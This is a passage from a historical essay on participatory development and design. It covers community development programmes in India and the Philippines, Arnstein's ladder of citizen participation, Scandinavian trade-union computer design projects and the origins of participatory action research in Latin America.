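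*The Rise and Fall of Community Development in Developing Countries, 1950-65* (Holdcroft, 1978) traces community development to British colonial experiments in Asia, to missionaries, and to Gandhi and the poet Rabindranath Tagore, as well as to the United States. Immerwahr's phrase "origins in the United States" is therefore too narrow. Holdcroft also reports that American and UN money went into expanding some small projects that the British and French governments had begun in Africa and Asia, so in those places aid programmes took over directly from colonial ones.

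### India's programme

India's national programme grew out of a project in one district. Albert Mayer, an American architect who had built airstrips in India during the war, befriended Jawaharlal Nehru and in 1948 started work in Etawah, in Uttar Pradesh. Mayer hired "village level workers" for their skill at getting people to take part, gave each of them about four villages, and held meetings where the workers did most of the talking while their superiors listened. He also appointed a "rural life analyst" to study the villagers' habits. Immerwahr thinks that Mayer, who admired the research in the internment camps, probably adapted the post from the analysts there.

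By 1954 the first area to join had roads to all its villages and nearly thirty new brick schoolhouses. Harvests on some fields in the district had risen by as much as half. Many of these figures come from Mayer's own book, but visitors were impressed too, including Chester Bowles, the American ambassador, who feared a communist revolution in India. Congress had set aside $54 million in aid for the country, and Bowles offered Nehru all of it if he would start a national programme. Nehru accepted after two hours of discussion.

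India's community development programme began in October 1952 with 16,500 villages. By April 1962 it covered 446,000 villages with 253 million inhabitants, and by 1965 it reached every village in India. Each worker now had between ten and seventeen villages, and Mayer complained that projects were starting with "the merest skeleton of personnel". The Americans had not forced the programme on India. Nehru called it "far the most revolutionary thing that we have undertaken", and Gandhians, socialists and Hindu nationalists all wanted to revive the village.

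Workers were supposed to start from villagers' "felt needs", but the government offered seeds, livestock, roads and vaccinations, and villagers soon learned what they could ask for. The anthropologist S. C. Dube observed that they picked what looked useful from a list of "externally determined targets", accepted a few more items under official pressure and ignored the rest.

The benefits went disproportionately to people who were already well off, and Immerwahr's account makes it fairly clear why. A worker responsible for a dozen villages needed local allies, and the official guide told him to look for "natural leaders", who were usually people with land or high caste. To keep their goodwill, he had to stay out of quarrels over land and caste. The ministry's secretary advised against saying anything that would embitter relations between the higher and lower castes. Irrigation helped people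 who owned fields, and roads helped people with crops to sell. On days of voluntary labour, upper-caste villagers sent their social inferiors to do the work. A 1965 survey found that 55.4 per cent of the leaders the programme had identified were Brahmins, members of the highest caste, and fewer than one per cent were agricultural labourers.

B. R. Ambedkar, who led the campaign against caste, had foreseen this, calling the village "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance". From 1959 the states handed more of the planning to elected village councils, some with seats reserved for the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable. Opler watched one of these councils in 1960. The man in the reserved seat carried the headman's messages, and at meetings he sat on the bare ground because he did not feel free to sit on the cloth with the other members. In the early 1950s villagers' contributions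 of labour and goods equalled 54.6 per cent of what the government spent, but by the mid-1960s they had fallen to 21.3 per cent.

In Kerala, the Communist chief minister, E. M. S. Namboodiripad, also wanted strong village councils, but he combined them with land reform and wanted peasants', students' and women's organisations to fight for influence in them. Nehru removed his government in 1959, before anyone could find out whether this approach worked better.

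Like Lugard, India's planners relied on local notables and got a distorted view of everyone else. But warrant chiefs owed their positions to the British, while a Brahmin landowner had his land and caste whether or not the Indian government approved of him. That government was too weak to bypass such people, and voters could remove it.

### The Philippines

The case for a colonial comparison is stronger in the Philippines, an American colony until 1946. Peasant rebels known as the Huks were fighting the landlords and the government that protected them. Edward Lansdale, an American working for the CIA, and Ramon Magsaysay, the defence secretary, offered farms to rebels who surrendered. Fewer than 1,000 families received one, and only 246 of them were former Huk families, but Magsaysay advertised the scheme widely in films and posters. The CIA then helped him win the presidency in 1953, though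 the historian Nick Cullather thinks the agency exaggerated its influence.

In 1956 Magsaysay set up a national community development agency. Its head met regularly with Gabriel Kaplan, a CIA agent who believed that Philippine democracy had to grow from the villages up. The CIA spent nearly $250,000 a year on Kaplan's work and arranged about $40 million more for it through open channels.

Washington had seriously considered land reform as an alternative. In 1951 it sent the economist Robert Hardie to study rural conditions. He recommended redistributing land, and the American embassy adopted his report as policy. But after Magsaysay's election, the State Department went back to opposing land reform, and Hardie resigned. Kaplan later explained the attraction of community development to a group of Dallas beef producers with investments in Latin America, telling them that better communication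 between the powerful and the mass of the people was "your insurance for survival".

Kaplan's speech is better evidence of co-optation than anything Cooke has on Collier at Acoma, because Kaplan stated the purpose himself. The programme's effect on the villages is less certain. Rural incomes seem to have become more unequal over the following fifteen years, but the statistics are poor. Community development probably contributed less by causing this directly than by taking the place of a reform that might have prevented it. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Thinking Big ... and Small About U.S. History in a Global Context* (2015), an article based on an interview with Immerwahr, Ferdinand Marcos later used the agency's line of control from the capital to extend his dictatorship into the countryside.

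### Did community development fail?

By 1960 more than sixty countries had community development programmes, about half of them national. Holdcroft puts direct American support at some $50 million over ten years, with a little less through the United Nations. That must be a narrow count, since Immerwahr reports that Bowles alone offered India more. By 1965 most governments had closed their programmes or cut them drastically. Political leaders had seen neither the stable local democracy nor the prosperity they had been promised, and American officials had moved their funding to food production.

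Holdcroft blames the programmes for accepting the existing local power structure. He thinks they did relatively well only in a few countries, such as South Korea, where most villagers farmed their own land. This fits the Indian evidence. However, Holdcroft helped to launch the South Korean programme, so an independent assessment of it would be useful.

Some reviewers of Immerwahr's book, *Thinking Small* (2015), thought he had concluded too much from his research. The reviewer for the Stanford Social Innovation Review enjoyed the stories but complained that "anecdotes don't add up to arguments". The reviewer argued that some local projects work and some do not, as with dams, and that dismissing them all is close to "glib". The complaint is partly fair. Holdcroft notes that poverty and food shortages in India became more widespread during the programme, but nobody knows what would have happened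 without it. The early reports of success, meanwhile, were mostly counts of workers trained and latrines built. Immerwahr's evidence is much stronger on who controlled the programmes than on whether they made villagers healthier or richer, and people can do well out of a programme they do not control, as Skinner's dressmakers did.

Mandler makes a different objection in *Modernization's Doppelgänger*. Immerwahr presents community development as a rival to modernisation, the attempt to industrialise poor countries from above. Mandler replies that many officials always wanted community development as a tool of modernisation, and that Immerwahr's idea of community is broad enough to cover both. If Mandler is right, it is misleading to say that planners in Manila betrayed the ideals of community development, because they were using it for what they had always wanted.

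### Maximum feasible participation

In 1964 Congress passed the Economic Opportunity Act as part of President Johnson's War on Poverty. The act created the Community Action Program, which funded local agencies to fight poverty with the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. Immerwahr argues that overseas projects provided a model for it. The links are weaker than those between the camps and foreign aid. Several of the sociologists who designed Community Action had trained at the University of Chicago, as had Spicer and Provinse, but a shared university is weak evidence of influence. Mandler says that community development specialists did not, on the whole, design the programme. For Mandler, the main connection was Oscar Lewis, an anthropologist who had evaluated India's programme and whose idea of a "culture of poverty" influenced American policy.

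The results of community action surprised the people who had voted for it. Federal officials had hoped to bypass mayors who were out of touch with the poor, and then discovered how angry the poor were. Some of the money went to a Black Arts theatre in Harlem run by the radical poet LeRoi Jones. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked on the War on Poverty, called the outcome "maximum feasible misunderstanding". Johnson's 1967 bill would have put mayors on the board of every community action agency, and Congress added supervision by state and local governments.

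Mandler suggests that participation had looked safe in India and the Philippines because officials there could count on landlords or an authoritarian state to contain it. In American cities, radicals could use the programme for their own purposes. Unlike Lugard's chiefs, they had organisations and followers that did not depend on a federal grant. When communities acted on their own initiative, as Creech Jones had said he wanted, the government responded by reducing their control.

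### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein watched this retreat from inside the government, as chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. In 1969 she published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in a journal for city planners. She defined participation as power, so people without power participate only when they gain enough of it to affect the outcome. Anything less, she argued, leaves things as they were while letting officials claim that they have listened to everyone. She illustrated the point with the French student poster that Birhane and colleagues later used.

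Her ladder has eight rungs, from the least power to the most:

| Rung | What residents get | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on committees that rubber-stamp official plans | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their attitudes, as if these were the problem | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | News of plans and rights, with no way to answer back | Tokenism |
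| 4. Consultation | Surveys and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | A few places on a board that can outvote them | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share in decisions, under rules neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority on the board, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme and its money | Citizen power |

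The important break on Arnstein's ladder comes between the fifth and sixth rungs. On the lower five, residents may speak and even be heard, but they cannot make officials heed them. Arnstein thought partnership, the sixth rung, worked best where residents had an organised base that held their leaders accountable, and money to pay those leaders and hire their own lawyers and technicians. She also observed that when officials came to share power, it was usually because citizens had taken it.

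Several of the programmes in this history are easy to place on Arnstein's ladder. The councillor Opler saw sitting on the ground had been placated. Kenya's plan to reshape "warped minds" was therapy, although Arnstein did not have detainees in mind when she used the term. Adding mayors to community action boards would have moved some agencies down from partnership or delegated power to placation.

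India's village councils are harder to place on Arnstein's ladder. A council that ran its own projects looked fairly high on it from Delhi, but a landless labourer might see the same council as one more body that his landlord controlled. Arnstein knew that neither the powerful nor the powerless were a single bloc, and said that she had simplified them to bring out the contrast. That simplification works better for a dispute between a neighbourhood and city hall than for a village divided by caste.

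She also set out the objections to citizen control, including that it could encourage separatism, cost more and be exploited by opportunists. Another objection was that residents might win control of a programme without enough money to run it. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's article describes a similar problem in Newark, Detroit and Oakland, where Black residents gained more control from the 1970s onwards as jobs left and budgets collapsed.

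## Trade unions and the design of computer systems in Scandinavia, 1970–1995

Norwegian workers already had the kind of organised base that Arnstein thought poor American neighbourhoods needed. Most belonged to a union, and the unions had close ties to the Labour Party. But in the 1960s, union leaders and employers, rather than the workers themselves, jointly ran the first large attempt to give workers more say over their daily work. Its main idea came from a coal mine in Yorkshire.

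### From a Yorkshire pit to Norwegian factories

After the Second World War, Britain had little money for new machinery, so the Labour government paid for research on how people could work together more productively. Some of the research funding went to the Tavistock Institute, which a group of psychiatrists and psychologists had set up in London in 1946. One of its founders, Eric Trist, had a student called Ken Bamforth who had been a miner for 18 years. Bamforth went back to his old pit, Haighmoor, and was so excited by what he found that he brought Trist to see it.

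According to Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen's *Action Research in Organizations* (2021), the two men found that before the mines had machines, colliers worked in small groups, chose their own workmates, shared all the tasks and drew equal pay. With conveyor belts, they worked in gangs of 40 or 50, each man doing one job, and output fell short of managers' expectations. At Haighmoor, the miners and local managers had revived the old groups while keeping the machines. Trist found few accidents, little absenteeism and high output. From this pit and others, the Tavistock researchers developed "socio-technical" theory, which treats the machinery and the social organisation of a workplace as two systems that have to fit each other.

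Trist later said that everything he had learned about groups "came together" underground, and he named Kurt Lewin, his own wartime work for the army, and group therapy as sources. Lewin was therefore one of several influences on the Tavistock researchers, and the miners had worked out their arrangement without him. A link to colonial administration would have to run from Collier through Lewin to Trist, but the evidence that Lewin got his method from Collier is only circumstantial.

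In Norway, the employers' confederation, the trade union confederation (LO) and the government ran a joint programme for "industrial democracy" that used socio-technical theory and reached the shop floor in 1964. Einar Thorsrud, a psychologist who had run a company, led the research and invited Trist to take part. The researchers expected that workers with more control over their tasks would become more positive, productive and active in democratic life. Like the Tavistock researchers, they were interested in technology, which had mattered less to Lewin.

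The first experiment took place in the wire-drawing plant of Christiania Spigerverk, an iron and steel company, where each man worked at his own bench and earned his own piece rate. The researchers proposed that groups of men tend several benches together, and promised that nobody would lose pay and that joining was voluntary. The shop stewards struggled to find volunteers. When the project manager explained the plan, about fifty men stared at the floor or looked out of the window, and some of the supposed volunteers had stayed at their benches only to avoid moving. Productivity did improve when conditions were right, and several men came to like having more contact with their workmates.

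Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen call this "democracy from above". Employers, union leaders and researchers had decided what self-management would mean before anyone asked the wire-drawers. Creech Jones had treated African villagers in much the same way when he told officials to arouse initiative that had not arisen by itself. But the wire-drawers were better placed than the villagers, because their pay was guaranteed and they could choose not to take part.

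The researchers learned from this and took a more advisory role in later experiments, but the plan to spread the new groups throughout Norwegian industry failed. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn quotes an evaluation which found that LO's leaders had supported the programme but officials of the individual unions took little practical part. In Sweden, employers took over the idea, and from 1975 their confederation promoted factories in which small groups ran their own part of production, but nothing changed higher up. In Ehn's view, this strengthened management's overall control. He and other researchers who sided with the unions kept some socio-technical methods but rejected the assumption that workers and managers basically wanted the same thing.

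### The Iron and Metal Project

Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian mathematician, became involved with the unions through his work on the programming language Simula. He and Ole-Johan Dahl had designed it at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute, and from 1965 companies in Norway and Sweden used it to analyse and redesign their production. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalls seeing that these analyses would tend to make people's jobs worse. He wanted analysts to work out the best use of labour twice, once for management's aims and once for the employees', and give the results to both sides. The people who paid for the analyses did not take him seriously. In 1967 he decided to approach the unions, just as their training school was about to ask him for a lecture.

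Local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union were by then asking its head office what to do about computer-controlled machine tools. According to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna 2009), the union's 1970 congress resolved to resist systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". The union was to carry out its own studies where management would not co-operate. It applied to the state research council for money to build up as much knowledge of computing as the employers had.

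The committee that handled the application met in the offices of the industry's employers' association. The association did not want the union working with "the radical researchers" at Nygaard's institute, and tried to move the project to a technical college it felt more comfortable with. The union's leader, Leif Skau, refused. Work began in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project in Norway that a trade union had conducted without the employers. The researchers still needed the employers' permission to see the planning and data systems at four companies. Nygaard attributes the employers' agreement to the strength of Norwegian unions, which he contrasts with those in Britain and the United States.

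His first plan was conventional. Two researchers would examine the systems at the four companies, ask union members what they wanted from those systems and propose changes. They would then write guidelines for system designers and for the union. The steering committee, the local branches and the union's national board liked the plan.

Over the summer of 1971 Nygaard became uneasy about the project. He gradually realised that it would produce some reports and two researchers who understood computers on the members' behalf, while the members themselves would learn little. Interviews with them would be of little use until they knew more about the systems. Ehn adds that the researchers had copied their research design from studies done for managers, who had been discussing for decades how to use such findings. The unions had not yet decided what they wanted from computers.

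That autumn the researchers asked the steering committee to scrap the plan and redefine a result as something the union did, locally or nationally, as part of the project or because of it. Reports would be useful only if they led to action. The researchers insisted on a vote, and the committee approved the proposal unanimously.

The four local branches now chose the problems, and the researchers worked for the branches. The project team wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing. From the summer of 1972, about thirty members at each workplace formed study groups of six to eight people. According to Ehn, the groups met at least twice a week for two or three hours. They began with problems that everyone in the plant recognised and looked for technical knowledge when they needed it.

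At Hydraulikk in Brattvåg, the union branch drew up a programme for its policy towards the company. The branch at Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer, evaluated a new control system. Members at an electrical engineering firm in Oslo studied how the plant was organised and what their working conditions were, and those at a bicycle factory in Sandnes looked at how the company was planning a new building. Nygaard reports that one branch, apparently Kongsberg's, got its company's production control system modified in several important ways.

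Union members wrote large parts of the reports themselves and presented them to the rest of the branch, which made important decisions by its usual procedures. A Norwegian company could refuse its workers' requests but did not control their research. Collier's specialists had also brought research to the people of Acoma, but the government there kept the power to impose a remedy.

The project also weakens the idea that Scandinavian participatory design inherited its method from colonial government. Nygaard attributes the new plan to faults in the old one, so the researchers arrived at a form of action research largely by correcting their own mistake. Any influence from Collier would have had to come through Lewin, Trist and a programme whose approach the union researchers then rejected.

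### What a worker could demand

The project ended in the spring of 1973. Soon afterwards Viking-Askim, a tyre manufacturer, wanted a new computer system to control production, and the union there asked Nygaard for help. In 1974 the union won what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees the right to receive information and to take part in designing and introducing such systems. LO and the employers' confederation signed a national agreement in April 1975. It let workers elect "data shop stewards", union representatives who specialised in computer systems. Nygaard later said there were about 2,000 of them. The stewards could also negotiate over privacy, and he believed that, as a result, Norway had few, if any, systems that spied on their users.

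A clause in Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 extended some of these rights to every enterprise in the country and to all planning and control systems, computerized or not. Sweden passed its Joint Regulation Act at about the same time.

| Rule | What workers or their unions could demand | Who decided in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's national data agreement, 1975 | Early information in language non-specialists could follow; all documentation on hardware and software; their own data shop stewards | Management, after the stewards had a chance to give their views |
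| Working Environment Act, Norway, 1977 | Continuous information about planning and control systems; training in them; a part in designing them | The clause gives no procedure for disagreements |
| Joint Regulation Act, Sweden, in force from 1977 | Negotiations before "major changes" and on any production issue; documents that management relied on in negotiations | The employer, if negotiations failed |

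Accounts differ on where the Norwegian clause on planning systems came from. Elgsaas and Hegna consider it a direct result of the Iron and Metal Project. In *User Participation*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994) credit the Act to the earlier programme that unions and employers ran together. Both could be right, since an Act on the whole working environment had many sources. For the clause itself, the evidence favours the Iron and Metal Project. Torbjørn Berntsen, the member of parliament who led the handling of the bill, had been a local leader of the metalworkers' union and had close ties to people connected with the project.

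Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, called Sweden's codetermination law the greatest reform since universal suffrage, but it soon disappointed many union members. Employers had to negotiate with unions, but they could go ahead without an agreement. A union with a collective agreement on codetermination could delay a decision, because its interpretation of a disputed point applied until the two sides settled the dispute. Private industry had no central agreement of this kind until 1982.

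These rights were worth more than similar ones would be to a residents' panel because data shop stewards had the backing of a union. Nygaard puts union membership in Norway at about 80 per cent. The stewards answered to the members who elected them and could call on a national union with its own school and experts. The workers they represented could also stop work. Ehn traces the Swedish reforms to a strike that iron miners in northern Sweden held without their union's approval. Workers elsewhere struck over new technology and their working environment. Norway's 1977 Act gave workers extensive rights to halt production that endangered their health.

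The reforms can be seen as co-optation, since they turned unofficial strikes into negotiations that employers and union leaders could manage. Ehn himself thinks the unions' campaign for democracy at work had largely faded by the time the rules took concrete form. But the unions kept their organisation and used their new rights. Elgsaas and Hegna conclude that Norwegian workplaces mostly introduced computers without conflict, largely thanks to the unions and the Act. Elgsaas was hardly a neutral judge, since he sat on the Iron and Metal Project's steering committee, and the lack of conflict does not show that workers wanted the changes.

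### DEMOS and DUE

DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, worked with unions at a newspaper, a department store, a metal factory and a railway repair shop in Örebro. The State Railways wanted the Örebro shop to use ISA-KLAR, a computer system that would break repairs into timed steps such as crawling into position and removing a pin. Management had included union representatives in its project groups from the start, but after two years the union was still unhappy with how little knowledge and influence it had, and it asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings.

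The researchers and the union agreed that the timings were minor compared with the loss of skill that the system threatened. In March 1976 the union set up its own investigation with 14 members. According to Ehn, the union's chances of changing the design from inside management's groups were "more or less illusory", because the technical discussions never addressed who would plan the work. The union demanded a halt until there was an agreement on codetermination. Its national leadership supported the demand, and management officially accepted it. Repair workers then designed an alternative in which teams would plan and carry out whole repairs.

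The union also demanded that the cost of any new system include the union's own parallel investigations. Ten years later, a report on the railway found that the managing director at Örebro had ideas about efficiency close to the union's. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to DEMOS.

DUE, a Danish project of 1977–1980, concentrated on teaching. *Creating Conditions for Participation* (Bødker, 1996) says that it offered a one-week course to up to 500 union members a year for about 13 years. When the Danish unions' school first asked for such a course, Nygaard was eager to help. His Danish colleagues told him to stay away, except perhaps on the last day, saying that Danish researchers should be the ones working with Danish unions. He agreed, though he had not enjoyed hearing it.

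### UTOPIA

By 1980 the researchers had found that a union could bargain over a computer system and still gain little, because the systems on sale offered so few choices. Newspapers were replacing manual layout and typesetting with computers, and printers in Britain and the United States were losing their trade. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted to help create a different system. The UTOPIA project, whose name stood for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective, began in 1981 and ran for about five years. Bauhaus Dessau describes the union's aim as protecting and enhancing the work of skilled graphic professionals.

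About fifteen people took part in UTOPIA, including graphic workers, computer scientists and social researchers from Sweden and Denmark. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, shows how much the project depended on friendly institutions. Most of its money came from a national technology board and the Swedish Center for Working Life, a research institute that parliament had created to bring researchers and unions together. A payroll tax on all employers funded the Center, whose statutes called for action research. The project's commercial partner, Liber, was state-owned. Of the two newspapers the project worked with, *Aftonbladet* was Social Democratic and *Information* was owned by its staff. Lundin doubts that UTOPIA could have happened without this support.

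The designers first tried to describe newspaper work with diagrams of how information flowed. The graphic workers found these too abstract to discuss, so the team built a mock workplace. According to *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, it included a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and colour slides of possible screens. People cropped pictures and laid out pages on this equipment as if it worked. They used a box of waxed cards to try different ways of organising the jobs.

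This overcame a difficulty Nygaard had met in 1971. A typographer might be unable to say in an interview what a page make-up program should do, but could pick up a wooden mouse, start laying out a page and notice what was missing. In the process, the designers learned the craft and the graphic workers learned what computers could and could not do. The underlying idea, which Ehn calls the "tool perspective", is that a computer program should be like a craftsman's tool, which takes skill to use and leaves its user in control.

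The team delivered a specification to Liber, which used it as the main basis for a pilot system called TIPS. *Aftonbladet* used the image-processing part in real production, and other newspapers tested the system. Unions could use the published requirements when negotiating over new equipment. About 50,000 members of the graphic workers' union received the final newsletter. But Liber ran short of capital before it could finish a commercial product. It sold the rights to a company that was interested mainly in image processing, so the page make-up tools at the centre of the project never reached the market.

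Ehn, who led UTOPIA, attributes this to the limited resources of small countries rather than to how the team worked. The sale of TIPS supports his explanation. But he also reports that graphic workers and journalists were competing for the same jobs on the new equipment, and he feared that their unions' failure to co-operate might do more harm than the newspaper owners. That problem was related to how the team worked, because it had involved only one trade in designing a system for an office that several trades shared. An observer in 1990 found that graphic workers had kept their occupations much better in Sweden than in Britain or the United States. TIPS is unlikely to explain this, because so few newspapers had it. The strength of Swedish unions is a more likely cause, though the comparison alone cannot prove it.

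### People the unions did not speak for

Computers also threatened the jobs of newspapers' perforator typists, women who retyped what journalists had written on typewriters. They would no longer be needed once journalists had computers. Two UTOPIA researchers argued in a report on these women that they could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of this idea in the work agreements that the project approved. They concluded that UTOPIA had continued the craft unions' old practice of protecting skilled men at the expense of women and unskilled men.

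Bjerknes and Bratteteig had tried to do better in their own Florence project (1984–1987). They chose to work with nurses because most nurses were women and earlier projects had mostly dealt with production work. They worked on two hospital wards and also brought doctors and nursing assistants into the project group. One ward system was useful enough that the hospital kept using it after the project ended. But they criticized Florence as harshly as UTOPIA. They had served one profession and paid little attention to the hospital as a whole, so they did not think they could claim that the project had supported workplace democracy.

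Ehn describes the Scandinavian workforce as "relatively homogeneous", which made it easier for a union to speak for everyone. By 1994 Bjerknes and Bratteteig thought this no longer held, because people worked under various kinds of contract and many had no work. In their criticism they do not mention migrant workers or the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, though this does not prove that the unions left them out. A Sámi metalworker had the same right to a data shop steward as any other employee in the plant, but the steward could not negotiate claims to land or self-government.

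Bjerknes and Bratteteig also questioned the contrast that union researchers often drew between their own work and the socio-technical school. They argued that both needed some co-operation from management in practice, since it was very hard to introduce technology against management's will. By 1994 they thought the socio-technical approach was better at promoting democracy within a workplace, because it tried to include everyone who worked there. Their objection is stronger against UTOPIA than against the Örebro union, which included a wide range of repair workers and made no progress until it withdrew from management's consultation.

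### Participation without the unions

An American visitor to UTOPIA's laboratory wrote an admiring article for *Technology Review* in 1985, and by the early 1990s the United States had a regular participatory design conference. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, report that designing "with" users was by then becoming accepted wisdom at the major software companies. Designers sometimes worked in the full Scandinavian style, but more often they borrowed only the mock-ups and role-playing.

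American unions were weaker than Scandinavian ones, and most software companies had no equivalent of a data agreement to satisfy. Advocates therefore justified participation as a way to make better software, because people who knew the work could tell designers things that no specification contained. Kuhn and Winograd thought the principles of participatory design applied in every workplace, whatever the relations between workers and managers. Nygaard had begun from nearly the opposite view, that the best system depended on whose aims it was meant to serve.

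At the 1994 conference Tom Erickson of Apple Computer suggested four ways to measure participation: how directly users dealt with designers, how long they stayed involved, how much of the system they could discuss, and how much control they had over decisions. Kuhn and Winograd place the Scandinavian projects high on all four. A company could score well on the first three by inviting a few users to work beside its designers for a year, and still make every decision itself.

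Two Scandinavian researchers argued that user participation improves the quality of systems before Americans did. In 1977 they gave three reasons for involving users: democracy, better knowledge for designers, and users who had realistic expectations and would resist change less. The arguments that managers already had reasons to accept spread most easily to the United States.

The same change was under way in Scandinavia. Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe it as a move from politics to ethics. The projects of the 1970s had tried to change laws and agreements, but from the mid-1980s it was up to each system developer to treat users fairly, with no professional organisation to turn to if an employer objected. Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues admitted that they had "become more of designers than of politicians". They also found it ironic that the work had hardly changed in the early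 1980s, when the unions were strong, but by 2000, when the unions were weaker, production had changed in roughly the direction the unions had wanted, with strong support from top management.

The loss of union power did not always make work worse, because managers had found that skilled, independent employees were productive. But workers who had gained more interesting jobs this way had no way to keep them if their managers changed their minds.

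Bødker worked on a project with the Danish National Labour Inspection Service that began in 1990. Researchers worked with both managers and staff at its Aarhus branch, where 40 to 50 people took part. They ran workshops, built prototypes and wrote a proposal for new technology on the branch's behalf. When headquarters decided to buy personal computers, the researchers could no longer do the prototyping they had planned, and they nearly gave up. They stayed on as consultants, sometimes for the managers and sometimes for the staff. Then a new manager arrived who had no history with them, and they could no longer rely on informal trust. By the end, the inspectors had portable computers and did their own writing, and control over the work had become more centralised.

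That project had unusually careful researchers and a joint committee of managers and employees, though the committee was mostly passive. Bødker describes worse conditions elsewhere. Users joined a design project without support from their colleagues and often without relief from their normal work, and they often could not call a meeting with fellow workers during working hours. Management made the final decision, then treated what these few people had said as the view of "the users". By contrast, the metalworkers at Kongsberg had taken a report back to their branch and let the other members decide what to do about it.

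## Participatory action research in Latin America, Africa and Asia, 1970–1991

In April 1971, a few months before Kristen Nygaard and his colleagues scrapped their first plan for the Norwegian metalworkers, the Mexican sociologist Rodolfo Stavenhagen told applied anthropologists at a lecture in Miami that their discipline needed decolonising. Applied anthropologists used social science to solve practical problems, usually for their employers.

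Latin Americans had reasons to distrust visiting researchers. In 1965 the US Defense Department cancelled Project Camelot, an Army study of what caused revolts and how governments could prevent them, after an outcry in Chile. Ordinary fieldwork also caused resentment, because villagers' answers went to a university, a ministry or a donor. Several critics, including the Sioux writer Vine Deloria Jr., complained that anthropologists knew a great deal about the needs of the people they studied but did nothing to help.

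### Social science for whom?

In *Decolonializing Applied Social Sciences*, Stavenhagen (1971) argued that applied researchers could not be neutral about politics, because politics had already shaped the jobs they were hired to do. He wanted them to give their findings to the people they studied, who needed them most and were least able to get them. He also wanted them to study the powerful and how they stayed in power, instead of always studying the poor. He thought a researcher could join a political struggle and still observe it carefully.

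The journal published the lecture with replies. Murray Wax objected that historians had always studied the powerful, and that anthropologists had been radical in paying attention to everybody else. Stavenhagen answered that Cecil Rhodes looks different depending on which side of empire-building one is on. James Silverberg doubted that anyone could study landlords on behalf of their tenants without being thrown out of the village, writing that "they have guns and we have not."

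Two other replies raised problems for the proposal to share findings. Nancie Gonzalez pointed out that peasants would find most of the literature about them irrelevant or untrue, since researchers rarely worked on problems that concerned them. Delmos Jones saw a "radical elitism" in the lecture because Stavenhagen had cast the social scientist as a teacher, although peasant organisations and unions had recently done more to politicise social scientists than the other way round. Jones wanted researchers to work on these groups' questions, even if the answers had no theoretical interest. Stavenhagen admitted to elitism and thought it probably came from having done too little activist research.

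Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator, spent years working on how to teach poor adults without talking down to them. According to UNESCO Chair CBRSR's *Continuing the Cartagena Journey* (2017), he began his literacy work with domestic maids in Recife in the 1950s. Brazil's military dictatorship later forced him into exile, and his *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* appeared in English in 1970. Freire argued that teachers usually treat a student as an empty account in which to make deposits, and that people taught this way learn to accept the world as they find it. He used the term *conscientização*, or conscientisation, for the process in which people discover that their situation has causes, that somebody benefits from it and that they can act to change it. His teachers first found out which words and problems mattered to the learners, then taught reading by discussing them. Learners then had to act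 on what they had understood and reflect on the results, because Freire thought action without reflection was mere activism.

With conscientisation, Freire expected people to need waking up, as Creech Jones had when he gave the instruction to arouse villagers who showed no initiative. It is hard to see what a Freirean teacher should do with a maid who thought carefully about her employer and decided she had no complaint. But the teacher, unlike a colonial official, did not govern the maid, and she could stop coming to class.

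### From the ministry to the land occupations

Orlando Fals Borda, the Colombian sociologist who did most to turn these ideas into a research method, began his career close to the government. In 1959 he and a Catholic priest, Camilo Torres, founded a school of sociology at the National University. Díaz-Arévalo says in *Orlando Fals Borda's participatory action research* that schools of this kind became integral to American development policy in Latin America. Fals Borda was vice-minister of agriculture in 1959–60 and worked on agrarian reform. His colleagues helped establish "communal action", a Colombian form of community development.

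Fals Borda lost faith in advising governments after he helped write the first sociological study of *la Violencia*, the political violence that killed about 200,000 Colombians between 1948 and 1958. The book, published in 1962, drew on thousands of interviews from a government inquiry, which a priest had kept. Politicians and even senior officers praised it at first. Then Liberals and Conservatives began using it against each other in Congress, the Conservative press attacked its authors, and after four months the leaders of both parties agreed that it was better not to discuss the violence. Torres joined a guerrilla group and died in his first battle in 1966. Fals Borda thought Torres had been far too confident of a quick military victory, and looked for a way to support the poor without taking up arms.

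Fals Borda resigned from the university in 1970. The following year he helped found La Rosca de Investigación y Acción Social, the Circle of Research and Social Action. Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda* names his partners as the economist Augusto Libreros, the sociologist Gonzalo Castillo and the journalist Víctor Daniel Bonilla. Fals Borda, Libreros and Castillo were practising Presbyterians, and their first money came from the Presbyterian Church in the United States.

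Fals Borda had helped found the church committee that made the grant and still sat on it. The Presbyterian synod in Colombia called La Rosca a communist organisation and accused the committee of American interference in Colombian affairs. Emery Lorentz, an American missionary, led the protest. Fals Borda resigned from the committee, and his church excommunicated him. La Rosca never received a second payment of $75,000, and the Swedish government's aid agency and a Dutch church foundation supported it instead.

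So a man who had recently published a book against "intellectual colonialism" was funding his research with money from abroad. Díaz-Arévalo gives no indication that the donors chose the topics. But the grants went to the researchers, whereas the Norwegian metalworkers' union had applied for its own money and could hold its researchers to account for it.

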